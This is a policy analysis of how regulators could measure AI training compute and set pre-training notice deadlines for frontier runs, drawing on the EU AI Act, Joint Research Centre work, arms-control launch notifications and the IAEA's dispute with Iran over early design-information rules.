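The European Commission and the industry guidance in the Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* both count every operation equally, whatever the number format. Chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so a developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit could train the same model on the same data in about half the time, but the compute figure would stay the same.

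The peak speed and the utilisation must use the same number format. If engineers measure utilisation as 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak but then multiply it by the 8-bit peak, the result will be twice what it should be. Datasheets may also list a higher peak that assumes the chip can skip zeros. Epoch AI says this higher peak is relevant only when running a finished model.

Sometimes a chip trains one model with 16-bit numbers while another model on the same chip generates text with 8-bit numbers. The chip's utilisation records do not separate the two. Erben and colleagues recommend using the 8-bit peak for everything, which may overstate the total but is unlikely to hide a large run.

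#### Sparse models and repeated data

For a sparse model, such as a mixture-of-experts model, P should include only the parameters active for each token. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for the dense models its formula is meant for. A provider that used that definition for a sparse model could overstate its compute many times over.

D includes every token each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens, for an estimated 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the data once would give about 9.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the 10²³ FLOP that the Commission uses as a guide to which models are general-purpose. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) also counts repeated tokens each time, and adds the compute used to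 generate answers in reinforcement learning.

#### Idle time and repeated calculations

Hardware breakdowns usually have little effect on pre-training compute. With 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 reduced utilisation by only 1 per cent. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that adds chips partway through should calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

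To save memory, developers also discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude this repeated work because it does not make the model more capable. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the chips' work from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer that measured everything its chips did could overstate its compute by a third.

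#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answers it learns from. This takes another forward pass, or 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated. Developers may also run the answers through a reference model, usually an earlier copy used to stop the trained model from changing too much, which adds another 2 FLOP. Learning from the answers takes the usual 6 FLOP. The total compute is therefore 10 × P × T, where T is the number of tokens in the answers, or 8 × P × T without a reference model.

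If all the post-training in the 100,000-chip run used reinforcement learning with a reference model, 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be enough for about 3.1 trillion tokens of answers. The formula assumes that the model learns from every answer. If the developer kept only one answer in four, generation would take 8 FLOP per parameter for each token kept, which is more than the 6 FLOP per parameter needed to learn from it.

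Generation takes up an even larger share of the chips' time. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, generation can consume 70 per cent of computing resources. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of time spent on generation rises as answers get longer. During generation, the chips keep reloading the model's parameters from memory, so they spend much of their time waiting. The developer cannot simply reuse old answers, because the model changes with every update.

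In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the effect while developing Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. For the reasoning models, generating answers took about eight times as long as the matching training step, and the chips assigned to training were idle about 75 per cent of the time.

A developer should therefore not apply its pre-training utilisation to reinforcement learning. If the post-training in the example occupied all 100,000 chips for 30 days, performing 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require an average utilisation of only 24 per cent. If the developer assumed 40 per cent, it would report about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for post-training and 4.1 × 10²⁶ for the whole model.

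### Forecasts and final figures

Before the run, the parameter method usually gives the more reliable forecast, because the developer has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data, which largely determine the compute. If utilisation turns out to be 35 per cent instead of 40, the 100,000-chip run will take 103 days instead of 90 but use the same compute. A developer that lowered the utilisation in the hardware formula but left the duration at 90 days would forecast too little compute.

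The plan may change, so the developer should also give a range. Suppose the developer might stop pre-training at 24 trillion tokens or continue to 30 trillion if the model is still improving, and expects post-training to add 10 to 30 per cent more compute. The total could then be from 3.2 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer could declare 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP as its best estimate, with this range and the assumptions behind it.

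This range fits within the European Commission's 30 per cent margin, which for an estimate of 3.7 × 10²⁶ runs from 2.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Commission also expects providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Frontier Model Forum accepts shortcuts in the calculation only if together they change the total by less than 5 per cent. The simple formula narrowly missed that standard for Llama 3.1 405B.

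After the run, the developer can replace its assumptions with the actual number of tokens processed and the actual chip-hours and utilisation at each stage. If the records showed 28 trillion tokens of pre-training and the planned amount of post-training, the final figure would be 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 7 per cent above the forecast. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept cluster-wide averages for runs of this size, since logs from individual chips would be unwieldy.

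The records have to show what the chip-hours cover. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for each stage of a released model, for example about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning and 763 for reinforcement learning, and says the list leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs. The 4,977 hours for the stage that trained the model on long texts include time spent starting the system and recovering from faults. Multiplying those hours by the utilisation measured while the chips were working would overstate the compute.

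A developer that used the total for its whole cluster could make a much larger error. Morrison and colleagues found that the final training runs for Olmo 3 accounted for only 1.49 million of the 8.34 million chip-hours used to develop and train the models. The rest went to experiments, failed runs and other development work, most of which a developer would leave out of the model's training compute.

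### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods usually agreed and differed by at most a factor of 2, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. In a smaller comparison, Epoch AI found that they differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues also show 23 pairs of estimates that differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A developer with complete records should be able to get the two methods to agree more closely.

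Outsiders who lack those records have much larger margins of error. Epoch AI considers its most reliable estimates accurate to within a factor of 3, its middle category to within a factor of 10, and its most speculative ones to within a factor of about 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is in the last group.

Experts disagree about which method developers should prefer. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works with any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. Epoch AI prefers the parameter method when it has enough information, because that method doesn't require guessing hardware utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum considers the parameter method more precise but accepts both.

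In their annex, Erben and colleagues recommend using both methods and taking the harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower figure. The choice of average can matter near a threshold. If the estimates were 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the harmonic mean would be about 9.3 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average would be 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above it. No single figure could have both of these estimates within the Commission's 30 per cent margin, so a developer whose estimates differ this much should look for the mistake before averaging them.

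Close agreement can also be misleading, because the two calculations may not be independent. Engineers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens processed per second by 6 × P, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. In the 100,000-chip run, about 3.34 million tokens per second gives 40 per cent. If the developer puts that percentage back into the hardware formula, it will get 6 × P × D again, even if it has the number of parameters wrong. To check the parameter method, the developer needs to measure utilisation without using P.

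## Choosing how early the notice must come

A developer can forecast a training run more accurately as the start approaches. An authority that asks for notice a year ahead gets a guess about a run that may never happen. It gets better figures if it waits until training has started, but it can then no longer ask questions before the run begins.

### What the developer knows at each point

*Training Compute Thresholds*, the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, identifies six points at which a developer could give notice, with approximate timings.

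| Point | When | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3 to 12 months before training | The most compute it will have, early design ideas and an approximate number of parameters |
| Architectural design | 1 to 3 months before | The architecture, the amount of data and a preliminary training plan |
| Scaling experiments | 2 to 6 weeks before | Which architecture and training settings work in small tests |
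| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | The final configuration and the chips it has committed |
| Start of training | Day 0 | The first measurements of how fast the chips are working |
| Completion | Usually 2 to 6 months after the start | The compute it actually used |

Erben and colleagues call the uncertainty at the first point very high. That is true of the run's size and date, but a developer planning a very large run can be confident much earlier that it will pass the threshold. The invented run has 100,000 chips, 90 days of pre-training, 30 days of post-training and an expected total of 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if the developer used the chips for only 30 days at 20 per cent utilisation, the run would use 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, five times the EU threshold. Only a developer planning a run close to the threshold has to wait for its scaling experiments to find out whether the run will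 pass it.

This matters in the EU. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* points out that the two-week notification period starts once the provider knows that notice will be required, even in the planning phase. The European Commission could therefore argue that the developer of the 100,000-chip run knew this months before the run started. The developer could reply that it might still have dropped the plan. Erben and colleagues ask regulators to define "reasonable certainty", which would help settle such disputes.

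The early stages can also be much shorter when a developer does a large round of post-training on a model it already has, because the developer doesn't need a new architecture and may need fewer experiments. A rule requiring three months' notice could then delay a run that took three weeks to plan.

### When developers commit their resources

Erben and colleagues recommend notice at the fourth point, when the developer can give a minimum and maximum duration but has not yet spent most of the money.

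However, the study gives three different times for this stage. Its table of knowledge points puts it a few days to two weeks before training. The executive summary says developers would typically be certain enough one to three weeks before the final pre-training. It then recommends a first notice once the developer has settled its compute allocation, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins". The first and last ranges do not overlap, and the study does not explain the difference. A developer may assign chips to a run before it settles the exact configuration, but three to four weeks before training falls within the study's own period for scaling experiments, when the plan may still change.

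Under the EU's rule, notice to the Commission may be due before or after training starts, depending on when the developer first knows that the run will pass the threshold. If the developer of the 100,000-chip run first knows four weeks before training, its notice is due two weeks before training. If it first knows three days before, the notice is due on day 11, when pre-training will have used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. A legislature that wants notice before training starts should therefore set a minimum notice period before training as well as a deadline that runs from the developer's knowledge.

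### Comparing the clocks

Under the American rule proposed in 2024, companies would have looked much further ahead, reporting each quarter on their plans for the next six months. If the 100,000-chip run were due to start on 1 March 2027, the company would have listed it on 15 October 2026, 137 days ahead, probably before it had designed the model. The company would have listed the run again on 15 January, 45 days ahead, when it could have corrected the first report. Officials can plan budgets and hire staff using a rough forecast several months old, but they need a firmer date to reserve particular evaluators.

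If a developer needs approval before training, it has to apply early enough for the authority to decide. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set up rules and processes for reviewing models. Wilkins (2026) describes this as effectively a permit system in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. The sponsors' summary gives no time limit for the agency's decisions.

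Waiting can be expensive. Erben and colleagues use a price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, at which the 100,000 chips perform about $2.4 million worth of pre-training a day. A four-week wait would cost about $68 million if the chips stood idle, though the developer could probably find other work for many of them.

A law can limit the wait by letting the developer proceed if the authority misses a deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this for evaluations before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would have to finish within a period set by law, or the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI doesn't suggest how long the period should be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a Markup* objects that the requirement would then have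 force only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If a legislature applied the same rule to approvals for training, an understaffed authority would in practice only receive notices.

Another approach is to let the run start but give the government power to stop it. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. But the summary lists no notice before training, so the Secretary could have the power to halt a run without knowing it was under way.

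| Rule or proposal | When the authority would hear of a run |
|---|---|
| US proposed rule of 2024 | Three to six months before the start if the company has planned that far ahead, with an update each quarter |
| Joint Research Centre study | Between a few days and four weeks before the start |
| EU AI Act | At most two weeks after the provider knows the model will pass the threshold, which may be after the start |
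| Sanders and Casar's bill | Before the start, early enough for the agency to decide |
| FRONTIER Act | Before or at deployment, through a public report on the model |

### Working back from what the recipient needs

The authority could also base the period on how long the people who must act on the notice need to prepare. Erben and colleagues give the example of evaluators who need four weeks to set up their infrastructure and assign experts, and so would have to be notified at least four weeks before the model was complete. Post-training in the 100,000-chip run should end on day 120, so evaluators who wanted to test the finished model would have to be notified by day 92. If this were the notice's only purpose, the developer could wait until pre-training was over to send it.

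Evaluators also need time to run their tests. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) sets out a plan for voluntary government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. The lobbying firm BGR expects some disagreement over that length in its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Suppose the developer of the 100,000-chip run wanted to give partners access on day 130. A full 30 days of government testing would have to begin on day 100, while reinforcement learning was still changing the model, and evaluators would need notice by day 72. If they insisted on testing the finished model for 30 days, the developer would have to delay partner access to day 150.

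Testing during the run requires earlier notice. If evaluators need four weeks to prepare, they would have to be notified by day 2 to examine a version of the model saved on day 30. Short runs leave even less time. For a ten-day round of reinforcement learning on an existing model, evaluators would need notice 18 days before the start to be ready by the end.

An authority that wants to ask questions before a run starts also needs notice before then, however long the run takes. If it spends a week reading the notice, gives the developer two weeks to answer and takes another week to consider the answers, it needs four weeks' notice. The American proposal gave companies 30 days just to answer, so a single exchange would have taken longer than four weeks.

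The right notice period depends partly on how long the run will last and when testing will begin. Belfield recommends that, before training, companies declare the expected start and end dates and state how many weeks or months evaluators will have. Evaluators can then judge whether the schedule is feasible and ask for more time while the developer can still change it.

### Notice of missile launches and military exercises

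States have long notified each other of military activities, with widely differing notice periods. The *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (1988) required the United States and the Soviet Union to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They wanted to reduce the risk that one side would misinterpret a launch and start a nuclear war. A day is enough for that, because the recipient only has to warn the people who watch for missiles. Notices go through the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, according to the official American statement (Reagan Library, 1988).

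Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a launch from a submarine, the launch area can be as large as a quarter of an ocean. A notice remains valid for four days from the planned date, so a country that postpones a launch by two days doesn't have to send another. It doesn't have to report a cancellation either.

Both countries appear to have kept this agreement. In TASS's *Russia, US notify each other on every ICBM launch*, Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, says that both still give notice of every planned launch. This is only one side's account, but both countries have satellites that can detect launches, so neither could expect to hide one.

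Countries adopted the Hague Code of Conduct in 2002 to limit the spread of ballistic missiles. It extends launch notices to many more countries and to space rockets, but it is not legally binding and sets no minimum notice period. The major powers were slow to make such notices routine. According to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*, Russia gave notice of its launches voluntarily for years. The United States did not agree to announce most of its missile tests and satellite launches until 2010. It did so partly to encourage Russia to reciprocate, which suggests that Russia had stopped by then.

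The Vienna Document, a set of military transparency rules for the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires much longer notice. States must announce exercises 42 days ahead if they involve at least 9,000 troops or certain numbers of tanks and other heavy weapons. This gives other governments time to judge whether an exercise might be cover for an attack and to prepare observers for the larger ones.

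The document makes an exception for exercises that commanders order without warning their own troops. A state can announce these when they begin. In February 2014 Russia ordered a sudden exercise of about 150,000 troops in the same week that its forces began to seize Crimea. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document to ask about the Russian forces near its border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded later that month.

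AI evaluators need weeks to prepare, as observers of military exercises do, so they need earlier notice than people who watch for missiles. Nuclear inspectors need even longer, and now ask for a plant's design before construction begins. A hidden training run is much harder to detect than a missile launch, so an AI authority should not expect compliance to be as good as it has been under the 1988 agreement on missile launches.

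### A schedule for the 100,000-chip run

Erben and colleagues recommend notices before training, after training and for the final model. An authority could also require developers to confirm that training has started and to report important changes.

In the schedule below, the authority has four weeks for questions before training starts. The schedule is based on training the model on 28 trillion tokens instead of the planned 26 trillion, so pre-training ends on day 97 and post-training on day 127.

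| Notice | Deadline | In the 100,000-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Two weeks after the developer knows the run will pass the threshold, or four weeks before the start, whichever is earlier | At least 28 days before the start: 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP expected, with a range of 3.2 to 4.7 × 10²⁶, ending around day 120 |
| Start | Within two days of starting pre-training, and again for any post-training above 10²⁵ FLOP | By day 2 and day 99 |
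| Material change | Within a week of the developer knowing about it | None |
| Completion | A short notice within two days, and a post-run report within 30 days | By day 129 and day 157: 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP used |

If the study's shortest estimate is right, some developers will have to file the first notice before they settle the configuration. They can give a range in that notice and narrow it when they confirm the start. The four-week minimum is also a waiting period, even though the authority can't refuse permission. It would delay a developer that decided on a run only a week beforehand. Developers of very large runs can usually avoid the delay by filing while they are still designing the model, since they already know the run will pass the threshold.

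A change could count as material if the developer expects the total compute to fall outside the declared range or the end date to move by more than two weeks. The 100,000-chip run ends a week late and within its range, so the developer would not have to report a change. But if it decided on day 80 to train the model on 40 trillion tokens, pre-training would last until about day 138 and the total compute would rise to about 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would have to report this by day 87, so that evaluators expecting a finished model on day 120 could change their plans.

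Unexpected abilities, which Belfield wants companies to watch for during training, should also count as a material change. If a test on day 50 showed the model was far better at hacking than the developer had predicted, the authority would need to know then, even if the compute and the dates had not changed.

For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer give notice when it commits to a training programme it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. The authority could then ask for quarterly reports while training continues.

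### Delays, cancellations and emergencies

Large runs often start late, and a new notice for every small delay would be a nuisance. The authority could follow the 1988 agreement and let each notice cover a range of dates. A two-week range would be reasonable for a training run, and a developer facing a longer delay would send a new date as soon as it had one.

A delay should not restart the four-week waiting period unless the plan has changed substantially. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 18 August 2026 and restarted on 28 August. If the company had needed to give four weeks' notice again on 18 August, it could not have restarted the run until 15 September. Such a rule would discourage companies from pausing a run when they have safety concerns.

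Unlike the missile agreement, an AI rule should require notice of cancellations. Evaluators may have reserved staff and equipment for the model, and the authority needs to know why an expected run never produced a model. If the developer cancels after training has begun, it should also report how much compute it used.

A developer might discover a dangerous flaw in a model customers already use and need to retrain it at once, without time for four weeks' notice. Most repairs would probably be small, but at the speed expected for post-training, the 100,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about five days. The authority could let the developer give notice and its reasons when such a run starts, then file the remaining details within a week.

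Under the Vienna Document, a state can use such an exception to avoid giving warning of its largest exercises. An AI authority should therefore accept an emergency notice only if waiting would risk serious harm, not because a competitor is about to release a model. It could also require an evaluation of the retrained model soon after the run, so that a developer would gain little by calling an ordinary run an emergency.

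## How the IAEA came to require notice before construction

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. Until 1992, it let states almost finish a new plant before reporting it. That year, its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that set its policy, asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted this rule in 2003 and suspended it in 2007, and states still dispute whether it was allowed to do so.

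The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, on all their nuclear material. Each state signs an agreement based on a common model with the IAEA. Details such as deadlines go into technical documents called Subsidiary Arrangements, in which Code 3.1 covers new plants.

### What inspectors do with design information

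Design information describes a plant and how its operator keeps track of nuclear material. Under Iran's safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), it includes the plant's purpose, capacity and location, the layout of the main equipment, the route nuclear material takes through the plant, and the procedures for measuring that material.

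Inspectors use the description to plan their accounting. They divide the plant into areas and choose where to measure what enters and leaves each one. They can then compare the operator's records with their own measurements. In August 2011, for example, an Iranian laboratory declared 270.7 kilograms of uranium metal and process waste, and inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011). These comparisons are unreliable if the plant has an exit that the inspectors don't know about, so they also visit to check that the building matches its design.

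The design description also gives inspectors a plan to compare with what is built. Iran's design for the main enrichment hall at Natanz had eight units, each with 18 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium. In November 2011 the IAEA reported 54 cascades in three of the units, the number the design specified.

States worry about industrial secrets, so the IAEA may request only the minimum information it needs and must keep that information confidential. A state can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive designs on the state's premises. The forms that states fill in, such as the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2008) for research facilities, are marked "confidential when completed".

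### Why 180 days was too late

Under the 1976 version of Code 3.1, a state had to report a new plant "normally no later than 180 days" before it was due to receive nuclear material. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) explain in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that this deadline was supposed to give the IAEA enough time to verify the design and plan its inspections. In practice, states reported between 30 and 180 days ahead.

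By then the plant was nearly finished. Inspectors could no longer check details visible only during construction, such as pipes already covered with concrete. It was also late to develop new monitoring equipment, find the money for it, or change the design to make inspection easier.

The state also controlled when the deadline fell, because the 180 days were counted back from the arrival of nuclear material. It could finish a plant in secret, leave it empty and still comply with its safeguards agreement.

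After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly housed in buildings next to ones the IAEA had been inspecting. Several large plants, including Ash Sharqat and Al Furat, were at an advanced stage of construction but had not yet received nuclear material. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, Iraq had no firm obligation to report them yet.

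But Iraq had also broken the rules that did apply, by putting nuclear material into undeclared plants at Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya. An earlier deadline would therefore probably not have persuaded Iraq to declare the unfinished plants, though it would have made hiding them a violation.

### The Board's decision in 1992

In November 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it or authorise its construction. The staff wanted to make it harder for a state to start operating a plant without the IAEA's knowledge, to remove doubt about whether the state intended to accept inspections there, and to give inspectors time to prepare. Britain, France, Russia and the United States supported the idea. They had little to lose, since the treaty doesn't require nuclear-weapon states to accept these safeguards.

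Other governments had practical objections. Germany, supported by Canada, Cuba and Egypt, argued that it would be hard to determine which information was relevant so early in a project. India and Zaire thought that early information was too trivial to justify the cost of collecting it. Bulgaria pointed out that foreign companies sometimes help design a plant and would have to consent to the disclosure. India and Pakistan wanted the IAEA to enforce the existing rules better before adding new ones.

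Brazil, also speaking for Argentina, suggested that states send the information in stages. In February 1992 the Board approved a staged version, which the IAEA's *Strengthening of the Safeguards System* (1992) summarises.

| When | What the state sends |
|---|---|
| When it decides to build the plant or authorise construction | Notice of the plant, with its purpose, capacity and location and any preliminary design |
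| As the design develops | Further details |
| At least 180 days before construction starts | A completed questionnaire based on the construction plans |
| At least 180 days before nuclear material arrives | A completed questionnaire based on the plant as built |

This largely met Germany's objection, because the first notice requires mostly information that a government already has when it decides to build a plant.

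However, the Board could not impose the new rule on states. It called on them to follow it and to amend their Subsidiary Arrangements, but each state had to agree to the amendment, and Iran took eleven years to do so.

### Iran accepts the rule, then suspends it

In 2002, published reports revealed that Iran was building a large underground nuclear plant at Natanz. The 1976 version of the code still applied to Iran. The main enrichment hall began producing enriched uranium in February 2007, so Iran would normally not have had to report the hall until about August 2006.

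In February 2003, after Natanz had become public, Iran accepted the modified code in an exchange of letters. Inspectors then found that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement in other ways, including experiments with undeclared nuclear material that went back decades. The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006 (Kerr 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Program*), and the Council ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 1976 version.

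In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, now usually called Fordow, near the city of Qom. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad called it "perfectly legal". Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, argued that it was not, and within days the IAEA's director general confirmed that Iran had violated its obligations.

Iran first moved enriched uranium into Fordow on 17 October 2011, so the 1976 version of the code would normally have required notice in April 2011, about nineteen months after Iran's letter. Iran may originally have planned to start the plant sooner, in which case it intended to give less warning than that. Under the modified version, the letter was late because Iran should have reported the plant before construction began.

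It was also unclear when Iran had decided to build Fordow. The United States claimed that construction started before March 2007, when Iran was still applying the modified code. If so, Acton points out, Iran had obviously breached the code, whether or not the later suspension was valid. In 2011 the IAEA was still asking Iran for more information about when it had made the decision.

### Could Iran drop the modified code?

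The IAEA considers the modified code still in force because Iran's safeguards agreement allows the two sides to change the Subsidiary Arrangements "by agreement" (Article 39) and contains no procedure for one side to suspend them. In June 2010 the Security Council added a second legal basis by ordering Iran, in Resolution 1929, to comply with its safeguards agreement and apply the modified code.

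Iran replied that its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified the change. Acton answers that the Majlis never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either, and that Iran regularly changes them without a vote. If the code did need ratification, the 1976 version Iran wanted to return to would be invalid for the same reason.

The Board's 1992 decision on the modified code was only a suggestion, since it called on states to act, but the code became more than that for Iran when Iran accepted it in 2003. According to South Asian Voices, an Iranian official still argued in 2011 that the code was "merely a suggestion". When the IAEA asked about plants that Iran had announced but not described, including ten new enrichment plants, Iran said it would provide the information in "due time".

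The agreement that the Majlis did ratify also weakens Iran's position. Article 42 leaves the exact time limits to the Subsidiary Arrangements, but it requires Iran to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". A state that builds a plant in secret for years can hardly claim to have met that requirement, whichever version of the code applies.

The IAEA has the stronger case, though no tribunal appears to have ruled on it. The safeguards agreement lets either side take most disputes to arbitration, but neither seems to have done so over the code.

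### From the nuclear deal to the war

Iran returned to the modified code as part of wider bargains over sanctions. According to Kerr, it provided some of the required information under an interim deal with six world powers in November 2013, and resumed applying the code under the 2015 nuclear deal. When that deal took effect in January 2016, the earlier Security Council resolutions ended, including the order to apply the code. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, after the United States had reimposed sanctions, and stopped applying the modified code again in February 2021.

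In December 2023 the IAEA saw in satellite images that Iran had broken ground near Darkhovin for a 360-megawatt power reactor, the IR-360. FDD's *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024) calls the failure to declare it a violation. FDD is an American think tank that was urging the Board to censure Iran. According to FDD, the IAEA reminded Iran in its February 2024 report that the modified code was a legal obligation Iran could not suspend on its own. Iran maintained that it was following the 1976 version, under which it did not have to declare the reactor until six months before nuclear material arrived.

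Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the same day the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities at other sites. Murphy, a Reuters journalist, reports that Iran said it was setting up the plant. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in.

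Iran has still not let inspectors see the plant or its design. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential November 2026 report in which the IAEA wrote that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. The IAEA therefore cannot tell whether Iran met even the 1976 deadline.

Cooperation largely broke down after the bombing. In July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending it. In September, Iran agreed with the IAEA on new inspection procedures but cancelled them in November, according to the Persian text of the IAEA's report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran argues that talks on restarting inspections cannot resume while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites, as The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted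 nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

In September 2025 the Security Council reinstated six earlier resolutions, which restored its order that Iran apply the modified code. A report by the IAEA (2026) lists Resolution 1929 among those the agency must now report on. Iran disputes the legitimacy of the reinstatement. EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, insists that the code "cannot unilaterally be suspended". In September 2026 a joint statement, the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), accused Iran of developing new facilities while still not applying the code.

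That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for "non-compliance", the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). By then the dispute was about much more than notice of new plants. The IAEA could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb.

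### What the rule achieved

The modified code changed what the IAEA could do when it learned of a hidden plant, though it did not stop Iran from hiding them. In September 2009 Fordow was still two years away from receiving nuclear material, so Iran would not yet have missed a deadline under the 1976 version. Because the modified version applied earlier, the director general could publicly declare a violation while the plant was still under construction, and the Security Council could order Iran to follow the code, citing it by name.

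Iran kept building Fordow anyway. It also changed the plant's stated purpose twice, first adding research and then raising the planned enrichment from 5 to 20 per cent. But once Iran had submitted a design, inspectors could follow the construction and compare it with each new version of the design. In October 2011, before the plant had enriched any uranium, they counted two complete cascades and part of a third.

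The rule may have had more effect on other states. By 2009, according to Acton, every non-nuclear-weapon state with significant nuclear activities had accepted the modified code. Two years later the IAEA reported that Iran was the only such state not applying it. Under the 1976 version, honest and cheating governments alike could say nothing about a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. Once almost every government reports its plans early, an undisclosed construction site is much more suspicious. Still, accepting the rule does not prove compliance, because a state may have hidden a plant that nobody has discovered.

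### How far a training run resembles a nuclear plant

A power reactor takes years to build, so inspectors who hear of the decision to build one have years to prepare. The 100,000-chip run would take about 120 days. A questionnaire due 180 days before the run, like the one the IAEA asks for before construction, would probably be due before the developer had designed the model.

Undeclared runs are also harder to discover in time. The IAEA could see from satellite images that Iran had started work on the IR-360, years before the reactor could receive fuel. Satellite images would not show a developer starting a training run in an existing data centre, where the same chips may have been serving customers the day before. Unless an employee reported the run, an authority would probably learn about it only after the developer had finished or released the model. It could still punish the developer,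 but it would not have the main advantage of the modified code, which lets the IAEA identify a breach before the plant operates.

The developer could also move a run to another country by saving the model's parameters on day 60 and resuming training there soon afterwards, if it had enough chips there. Information about the first data centre would then be of little use to inspectors, so the developer should have to report any change of site.

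A data centre resembles a nuclear plant more closely than a training run does. Data centres take a long time to build and stay in one place, and satellites should be able to detect one large enough for 100,000 chips. A training run is more like the processing inside the plant, which states report separately through regular accounts of their nuclear material and notes on what the operator plans to do next.

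An AI rule could copy both parts of this system. Owners would report a large data centre when they decided to build it, and developers would declare each large training run inside it. The rule the United States proposed in 2024 would have covered both, but only up to six months ahead, and owners could report a planned data centre much earlier than that.

Outsiders would find it hard to date a decision to build a nuclear facility or to carry out a training run. The IAEA spent at least two years asking Iran when it had decided to build Fordow. An AI company commits to a run in several steps and could describe any of them as provisional. An authority could ask for the dated document in which managers approved the run, but a company could postpone that document to delay its notice.

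The IAEA's rule partly solves this problem by adding deadlines tied to the start of construction and the arrival of nuclear material, which inspectors can observe. A minimum notice period before training would work the same way. The start of training is harder to observe than construction, but the developer's computer logs should at least record it.

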